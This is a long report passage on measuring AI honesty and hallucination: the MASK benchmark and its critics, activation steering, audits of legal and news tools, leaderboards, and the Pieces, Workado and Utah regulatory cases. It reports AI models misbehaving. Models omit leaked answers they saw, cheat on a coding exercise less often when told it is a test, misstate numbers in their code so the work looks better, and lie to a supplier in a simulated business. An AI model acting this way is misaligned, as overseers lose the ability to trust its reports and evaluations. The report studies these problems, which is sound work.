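Anthropic has tested omissions separately. It gave Claude models problems whose answers they could find in files they weren't supposed to use, and checked whether they reported seeing them. Even when explicitly told to report such leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it saw one. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model tested became less likely to mention the leak. Most of them admitted it when asked directly. A test like MASK would miss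 this behaviour because the models can leave out the leak without saying anything false.

### Role-play, changed beliefs and reflexes

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question whether the contradictions that MASK finds are lies. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector for this needs test cases that are definitely deceptive, and they argue that existing tests don't provide them.

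One of their examples is a MASK item in which the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The prompt tells the agent about a security incident and adds that power cuts could explain any gaps in the records. When the president asks whether there has been a breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that the documents are secure, which MASK would label a lie. But the reply begins "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and includes more stage directions. It reads like fiction, and saying something false while playing a character isn't lying.

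Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like these in real use. The larger and newer models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts collected from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. The researchers point out that the questions themselves may have made the models more suspicious. But the stage directions appeared without any such question.

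A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it kept to that identity under most questioning, so its false statements about its maker may have been sincere mistakes. With MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid changing the model's beliefs by excluding prompts that present new evidence for a false claim.

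Some misleading behaviour doesn't involve any beliefs about the listener. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, because whining has worked before. If it keeps doing this with an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit rather than trying to mislead. Researchers could test language models in the same way, by varying what the listener already knows and checking whether the model's false statements change. MASK builds an intention to mislead into the situation instead of testing whether the model has one.

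Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the false answers were not mistakes, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its answer was false.

The objection matters less when a model's output could mislead someone outside the conversation. Some MASK items ask for disinformation, and a false news article deceives its readers whether or not the model was role-playing. The objection is much more serious for a hospital that wants to predict whether a model would lie to a real patient.

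### Comparing models without certifying answers

MASK's defenders can reply that it compares how readily models lie and does not certify individual answers. A few wrongly labelled scenes would do little harm to such a comparison if they affected all models equally. Smith and colleagues accept that Ren and colleagues present MASK as a comparison, but note that the method labels every item and that other researchers have used it to test for deception.

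Models probably differ in how often they treat a prompt as fiction. If larger models do so more often, they may play the assigned part more readily, and MASK will record more lies. That could explain some of the negative correlation between computing power and honesty. It can't explain why gpt-oss-120b scores nearly 40 points higher than Qwen3-Coder, which has four times as many parameters. Differences that large probably reflect how developers trained the models to handle instructions that conflict with the truth. A gap of two or three points could have many other causes.

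The reply therefore works for large differences between models, but it also limits how anyone can use the score. A model that lies on 5% of MASK items may lie far more or far less often in a hospital, where the pressures are different, and nobody can tell from the score which of its answers to doubt.

### Raising the score by steering a model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, raised a model's MASK score without retraining it. They recorded activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it writes, from Llama 3.3 70B in 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had made a mistake and the affected user asked about it. The model answered once under instructions to report the mistake truthfully and once under instructions to deflect. The researchers then used a simple classifier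 to find the direction in which the two sets of activations differed.

As the model writes, a program checks the activations for each word fragment. If they fall on the dishonest side, the program shifts them towards the honest side. One method moves them to a fixed target, and a gentler one reflects them across the boundary. The table also shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

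| Steering method | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflection | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The best honesty score came with a 16-point loss in general knowledge. This calls for caution, because damaging a model can raise its MASK score. If steering makes a model's neutral answers less consistent, MASK will register fewer beliefs for the model to contradict, and the model's score will rise. The reflection method is better evidence of a real change, since it produced about four-fifths of the improvement and lowered the MMLU score by only about three points.

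Some of the improvement may also consist of evasions. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the share of honest answers, but Ren and colleagues found that the same model, unsteered, answered only 24.7% of items honestly. It avoided lying on 55.1%, which is much closer to the 53.6% in the table. Herbster and colleagues' score therefore probably counts evasions and missing beliefs as honest, so the increase doesn't show how often the steered model told the truth.

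The effect carried over to quite different situations. In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors by reflection raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 80%. This suggests that the effect is not specific to MASK. It is harder to tell whether steering makes a model more honest or more likely to drop an assigned role, because the impostors, like the characters in MASK, are playing a part.

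A model can score high on MASK and still be untrustworthy in other respects. Herbster and colleagues trained a version of Llama on risky financial advice, which led it to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering towards a fixed target raised the score to 79.4%, but the steered model still gave misaligned answers 24% of the time, while the original model gave none.

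### When models recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models by comparing the activations for MASK prompts with those for real users' messages. They first used 16 pairs of short prompts to find the direction that separated "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used that direction to sort the longer prompts, separating MASK from real users' messages. At its best layer, every model had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

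Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK prompts contained no sign that it had recognised a test. A model's failure to mention a test therefore isn't evidence that it took the scenario for real. The activations don't prove that it recognised a test either, since MASK prompts also differ from ordinary messages in subject and style. The study did not measure whether recognising a test changed how often the models lied.

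Recent models are better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in Anthropic's June system card, asked models to distinguish real conversations from artificial copies. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one of the institute's safety tests, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to a figure in the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's behavioural test transcripts, an AI judge working from the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The essay's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't adjust the test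 results for it.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming exercise designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the exercise was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. It measured cheating in a single exercise, not lying.

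Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Andon Labs, an outside company, tested Claude Fable 5 by having it run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Anthropic, the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted lower prices. It often justified its misconduct by noting that the simulation could not harm anyone. A model may lie more in a test than in real work if it treats the test as a game, or less if it treats it as an inspection, so a MASK score could be too low or too high.

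One way to test honesty separately from accuracy is to compare a model's claims with its actions. Smith and colleagues suggest that such evidence may be clearer than anything in a conversation, because actions can contradict a claim in a way that words alone can't. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used certain numbers, but its code contained slightly different ones, and the difference affected what the code did. A reader can check the code without asking the model what it believes. Carelessness could still explain a single mismatch, but it is a less plausible explanation if the errors consistently make the work look better.

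### What a faithfulness score reveals about honesty

MASK measures one part of honesty, which is whether a model will assert the opposite of what it consistently says when nothing is at stake. It measures this separately from accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the model intends to deceive, and it doesn't cover deception by omission.

In one group of MASK items, which includes the secret service item, a faithfulness check gives nearly the same result as an honesty check. The prompt contains the facts, so the test omits the neutral questions and compares the answer with the prompt. A faithfulness grader could make the same comparison and would mark the agent's assurance as unsupported. When the prompt gives a model the truth and a reason to depart from it, an unsupported claim is some evidence of a lie.

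A model that summarises a hospital stay usually has no reason to lie, so its unsupported claims are more likely to be mistakes. A hospital that sees a faithfulness score rise from 90% to 98% has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the system is honest.

To investigate the summary that gives a daily dose of methotrexate, a hospital could borrow MASK's method and ask the model several times, without showing it the record, how often patients take the drug for arthritis. If the model always answers "weekly", it has the relevant knowledge. The summary still might not be a lie, since the model may have treated the record as better evidence about this patient. The hospital could then ask whether any dose in the summary looks dangerous. If the model immediately picks out the methotrexate, it could have warned the doctor, although the question may have prompted a check it hadn't made while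 writing. MASK would not count the missing warning as a lie.

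## Error rates found in tools already in use

In a laboratory test, researchers usually choose both the questions and the source documents. A product on sale must find its own sources, and its users can ask anything, including questions based on a mistake. Several groups have therefore asked finished products realistic questions and had lawyers, journalists or fact checkers examine the answers.

### Legal research tools in 2024

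American lawyers look up case law mainly in databases from two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In late 2023 and early 2024 both added AI tools that search a database and write an answer from what they find. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that searching the database first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

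In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varied by place or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers took 40 questions from an existing legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the list before the test, so they could not later drop questions the tools had answered well.

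Legal experts labelled every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its citations supported it. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, the answer is grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded, and if it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

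Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it was both correct and grounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

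Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate largely because it didn't completely answer most questions. Excluding incomplete answers, the rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a rate of 17% and six or seven for a rate of 33%. The labels add some uncertainty. A fourth expert relabelled 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. If every disagreement were over an answer wrongly labelled as hallucinated, Lexis+ AI's true rate could be as low as 2% or 3%. That is unlikely, because the researchers later rechecked every answer they had labelled as hallucinated and got nearly identical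 results. They also published examples that any lawyer can look up. In one, the output of Westlaw's tool included the false statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

A vendor could fairly object that one false statement makes a whole answer count as a failure. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. If each answer makes about 20 claims, a vendor can report that 98% of claims are accurate while a field study of the same product finds errors in 33% of answers. Either way, a lawyer can't tell from the answer which claim is wrong.

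The questions may also have been harder than a random sample of lawyers' searches. Their difficulty is only a limited explanation for the errors, because the tools did best on the false-premise questions and still made many errors on general research.

The results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how either company's current tools perform. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's main AI tool and provided access only after the researchers had published their first results.

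### Real citations that don't support the answer

LexisNexis's claim about its citations covers only whether a link leads to a real document, so it could be true even though Lexis+ AI failed on one question in six. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation ruling, in every answer. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which Luther was the plaintiff and another judge wrote the opinion. Regulators can penalise misleading accuracy claims, but this one is so narrow that it may be literally correct.

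A faithfulness grader would miss some of these errors. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real decision, never overturned, that described the old standard. A grader checking the answer against that decision would probably have accepted it. Magesh and colleagues would have rejected it, because they require the cited source to be the law that governs the question.

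In another example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in *Second Life*, an online game. The opinion contains nearly the same words, so a search for the phrase would find them, but they describe an announcement by the defendant.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but kept the statements based on them. If so, the filter made the citations look better but also removed the evidence a lawyer needed to notice the error.

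Hospitals could use the same two labels for AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians would take a random sample and mark whether each claim is supported by the record and whether it is true. They could sample drafts to measure how often the system makes mistakes, or signed notes to measure how many of those mistakes doctors missed.

### Invented cases in court filings

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

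The tracker's total is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The increase could come from wider use of AI or from opponents and judges checking more carefully. The total also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to catch. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read the opinion to see that a brief reverses its meaning.

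Other professions have made the same mistake. According to Voss, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government review that contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

### AI assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer news questions in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20% (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

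Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The overall rate for the four assistants was 45%, so if each supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any one product.

The 20% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether the news is true, since an answer can be correct and still fail to credit its source. The broadcasters have an interest in sourcing because assistants compete with them for audiences. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU still cited the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026, when it called for enforceable rules on AI companies. The accuracy labels depend less on who assigned them, because anyone can check a date or the name of a prime minister.

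BBC journalists had earlier found significant issues in 51% of the answers they reviewed, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The EBU and BBC did find some improvement since then, but they warn that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with the BBC's first study, so the fall from 51% to 45% does not measure progress.

The definition of failure made an even larger difference in a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to review the underlying data. The request is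 reasonable because much of the gap between 36% and 90% depends on what the reviewers regarded as bias or a poor source.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got more favourable results when they asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Known propaganda may be an easier subject than a current election, since fact checkers have often written about it already.

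*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A claim-by-claim faithfulness score would not detect this failure, because every claim could have a source.

### Two leaderboards with different hallucination rates

Buyers who can't run their own field study often consult public leaderboards. Two well-known ones publish a "hallucination rate" for each model, but the two rates measure different things.

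Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only the information in each article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the company's HHEM classifier scores below 0.5. Even a correct fact can make a summary count as a hallucination if it comes from outside the article.

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, supplies no article. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which test what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the rate as

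hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one.

| | Vectara | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a supplied article | Answer a question from memory |
| What counts as an error | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 | A wrong answer |
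| What the errors are a share of | All summaries the model wrote | All questions it didn't answer correctly |
| Effect of declining | Removes the article from the calculation | Lowers the rate |

Claude Fable 5.2's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. At its highest setting, it answers 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21) because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly.

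LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model can get that rate by answering 10 questions in 100 correctly and 7 wrongly, and declining the other 83. Such a model would rarely mislead anyone, but it wouldn't be much use.

Journalists can easily misread such a rate. Voss writes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions". By Artificial Analysis' definition, the 4.2% is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Voss also places the model among those that got at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of all questions, less than the article suggests.

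Vectara gives Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model when it came out in late 2025, a rate of 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for the smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the tasks in Google's FACTS grounding test, which also supplies the text. Its two rates differ because the tests use different documents, instructions and graders. Vectara sells its grader, and Tamber and colleagues, researchers connected with the company, found that another method, FaithJudge, agrees more closely with human judgments. A gap of a few points between two models on Vectara's leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful.

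Both organisations have also made their tests harder. Vectara switched to longer, harder articles after the top models' results bunched together, and the rates rose. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. A buyer who compared last year's rate with this year's could conclude that an unchanged model had got worse.

Artificial Analysis now also runs a test that resembles legal work more closely, with 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. Its current version gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The checker compares the work with the task's source documents, so it can catch an invented clause in a contract summary. The Harvey test doesn't repeat Magesh and colleagues' test of whether a tool finds the law in force.

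### Full Fact's daily questions

Most field studies test on a single date, which is a weakness because products can change from one day to the next. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about viral claims just before it published its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real.

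One Gemini model falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles that a faithfulness grader might well have accepted as support. Full Fact published a count of errors but not a rate, so the trial can't show how often users would encounter an error.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers. It retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers "consistently debunked" them. The first objection is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an earlier generation, though the newer one also made major errors. The retest is much weaker evidence, because Full Fact's articles were online by then, and Full Fact had already found in its trial that models often corrected their answers by citing those articles. The retest therefore doesn't show what a user would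 have read on the day the picture spread.

OpenAI made a similar objection about the developer channel, and added that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That could explain why a model failed to recognise a fake, but a confident statement that a picture is real would still be unjustified if the model never received the image.

*A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a permanent test that Full Fact is now building. Full Fact plans to ask leading models the same questions every day, record the answers, and publish the results in full. Its staff assess the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The questions and Full Fact's benchmark answers are public, so a reader who disagrees with a verdict can examine it. This makes the test closer to verification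 than a leaderboard that reports a single percentage from a secret dataset.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, gave the first results, covering ten weeks and 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a user in Scotland could receive a statement that is true and well sourced for England.

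Asking a model the same questions every day is a good way to reveal inconsistent answers, but it adds little breadth. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions produce about 1,540 answers per model, but these cover only 22 subjects. If a model consistently got two of the questions wrong, its error rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%.

Publishing the questions also lets developers correct their models' answers to those questions without improving the rest. Artificial Analysis limits this risk by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, average scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there was little sign that developers had trained on the public ones. Full Fact could make the same comparison by holding back some of its questions and publishing them later.

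## What regulators ask for and what enforcement cases show

A company that advertises an accuracy figure may have to defend it to the authorities. Officials in Texas and Washington have used ordinary consumer protection law against two AI companies over figures they published. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty on accuracy, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

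### Pieces Technologies and "less than 1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that writes summaries of hospital stays inside the patient's electronic record. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It credited AI techniques and human supervision, and said it guaranteed the rate in its contracts. Its chief executive expected to reach less than one error in a million summaries.

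The company later advertised a much lower rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists two claims, a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and both are a hundredth of the 2023 figure. The software may have improved that much, or the company may have changed what it counted. The headline of the 2023 announcement gave the rate as "<.001", which means 0.1% if it is a proportion and 0.001% if it is a percentage, so a change of units alone could produce the same difference.

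The number of errors also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per claim. Fierce Healthcare puts the company's total at more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, 54 of those would be faulty, while the 2023 rate would allow 5,400. If the company instead counted errors per claim, and each summary makes 30 claims, one per 100,000 would mean about 1,600 errors.

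In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". But the announcement doesn't give a corrected rate or explain how investigators tested the software, so the case doesn't establish how often it made mistakes.

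Pieces denied any wrongdoing. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company stands by its hallucination rate, which it calculated using a classification of errors by severity. It says the industry had no common classification for hallucinations in hospital summaries. It also says the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, and that Paxton's announcement was wrong to bring in safety.

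The lack of a common standard is a fair defence against the charge of lying, since nobody can show that a rate is false without knowing what it counts. It does little to justify the advertisement, because hospitals had no common standard for interpreting "severe" either. If a summary copies a daily dose of methotrexate from a faulty record, the error could kill the patient, but a company that counts only statements that don't appear in the record would not count it. Different definitions can produce very different error rates. In an early pilot that Clinical Trials Arena describes, 21 of 50 GPT-4o summaries of medical notes contained incorrect information. That study tested another system and counted errors of every severity, so it doesn't contradict Pieces' figure.

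Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise that the state filed in court. The obligations run through 2029, with periodic monitoring, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024). Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end the obligations after one year on request.

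The settlement's main term, quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), requires Pieces to disclose what any metric it advertises means and how the metric was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) adds that the company must give every customer documentation on its training data or models and on its products' intended use, known limitations and possible misuses. It must also avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing methods and the definitions of its metrics.

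These terms would let a hospital find out that a "hallucination rate" was a grader's output. However, they set no minimum accuracy, and the disclosure rule doesn't expressly require the grader's error rates or a confidence interval. The auditor option is also limited, because a hospital could learn that someone had approved the figure without learning what it measures.

### How many checks a rare error rate needs

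Suppose the true error rate is p and people check n outputs that fail independently of one another. The chance that they find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5% for a given p, a clean result is good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the true rate is lower than p. For small p, this takes about 3/p clean checks, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one finds an error |
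|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 100 | about 160 |
| 0.6% | about 500 | about 790 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

A group of hospitals could have tested Pieces' 2023 figure of 0.1% with 3,000 summaries. Testing the later figure would take 300,000. Clinicians in VeriFact needed nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, checking 300,000 claims would take one person about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. Checking 300,000 whole summaries with 30 claims each would take more than 180 years. The millions of summaries already written are evidence only if somebody checked them, because an absence of complaints shows only that no one reported an error.

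A grader's raw score can't replace those checks. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs, it will wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 outputs, while the claim allows only one real error in that many. Correcting the score for the grader's mistakes would require knowing its false-alarm rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point.

A grader could still do most of the searching for severe errors. Suppose it catches at least 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. It screens 333,000 outputs, and people check the roughly 3,300 it flags. If they find no severe errors, the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and people have checked only about 1% of the outputs.

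It is harder to show that the grader catches 90% of severe errors. For the same level of confidence, the vendor would have to test it on at least 29 severe errors, and it would have to catch them all. A system that makes one such error in 100,000 outputs would produce 29 in about 2.9 million outputs. The vendor would have to take examples from a worse system or plant them, and planted errors may be easier to catch. Even then, the final claim would combine two results that each have a 5% chance of being misleading, so the vendor could guarantee only about 90% confidence in it.

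### Workado's 98.3%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, challenged an accuracy claim by Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

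According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did no testing of its own and took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published much worse results for other kinds of text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

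The students' measurement may have been sound, but Workado mistakenly applied it to marketing copy, which the students had not trained the model to judge. A vendor of hospital summaries would make the same mistake if it tested a faithfulness grader on news articles and advertised the result to hospitals.

The FTC's own announcement was careless with the numbers. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Overall accuracy also depends on how well it recognised human writing. If the two published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the results for 1,000 texts would be:

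| | AI-written texts recognised | Human texts recognised | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 266 of 500 | 479 of 500 | 745 of 1,000 |
| Coin toss | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

A coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of the human writers, while the detector would have wrongly flagged about 4%. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it will pass as human, which is the case the complaint describes, but it is wrong for a teacher checking a pile of essays. Still, even 74.5% accuracy is far below the 98.3% Workado claimed.

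The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC approved the final order 3–0 after a public comment period. As in the Pieces case, the settlement meant that no court ruled on the evidence, but the public can check this allegation because the FTC named the model and gave the test results.

The order is more demanding than the Texas agreement. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that Workado may make claims about a detector's performance only if it has reliable evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must keep the evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. Most of the order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088. The order binds only Workado, and only for products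 that detect AI-made or AI-altered content.

Those three words describe most of what a faithfulness score needs: enough labelled cases (quantity), labels and test material that fit the product (quality), and results that still apply to the version on sale (timeliness). The FTC has not set numerical thresholds for them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training.

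### Utah's staged review

A regulator can also limit what a system may do until people have checked enough of its decisions. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

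If the first 100 reviews find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 clean reviews, it is probably below 0.6%, and if one of the 500 finds an error, that figure rises to about 0.9%. The first stage is fairly easy to pass, because a system that makes a mistake in 2% of cases would still have a 13% chance of 100 clean reviews, though almost no chance of 500.

These claims are much weaker than Pieces' one in 100,000, but people can establish them. The weekly samples will not get close to Pieces' figure either, because if physicians checked 20 cases a week, they would take 288 years to reach 300,000. Utah instead relies on making errors less harmful. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so a wrong choice should usually do less damage than a wrong dose of methotrexate.

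The bounds assume that the physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble the first 500. A physician who sees the AI's choice before deciding may accept a doubtful prescription, just as a hurried annotator may accept a doubtful summary. Having a second physician decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer would help measure how often this happens. A major change to the model would weaken the earlier evidence, so the state should then return to reviewing every case.

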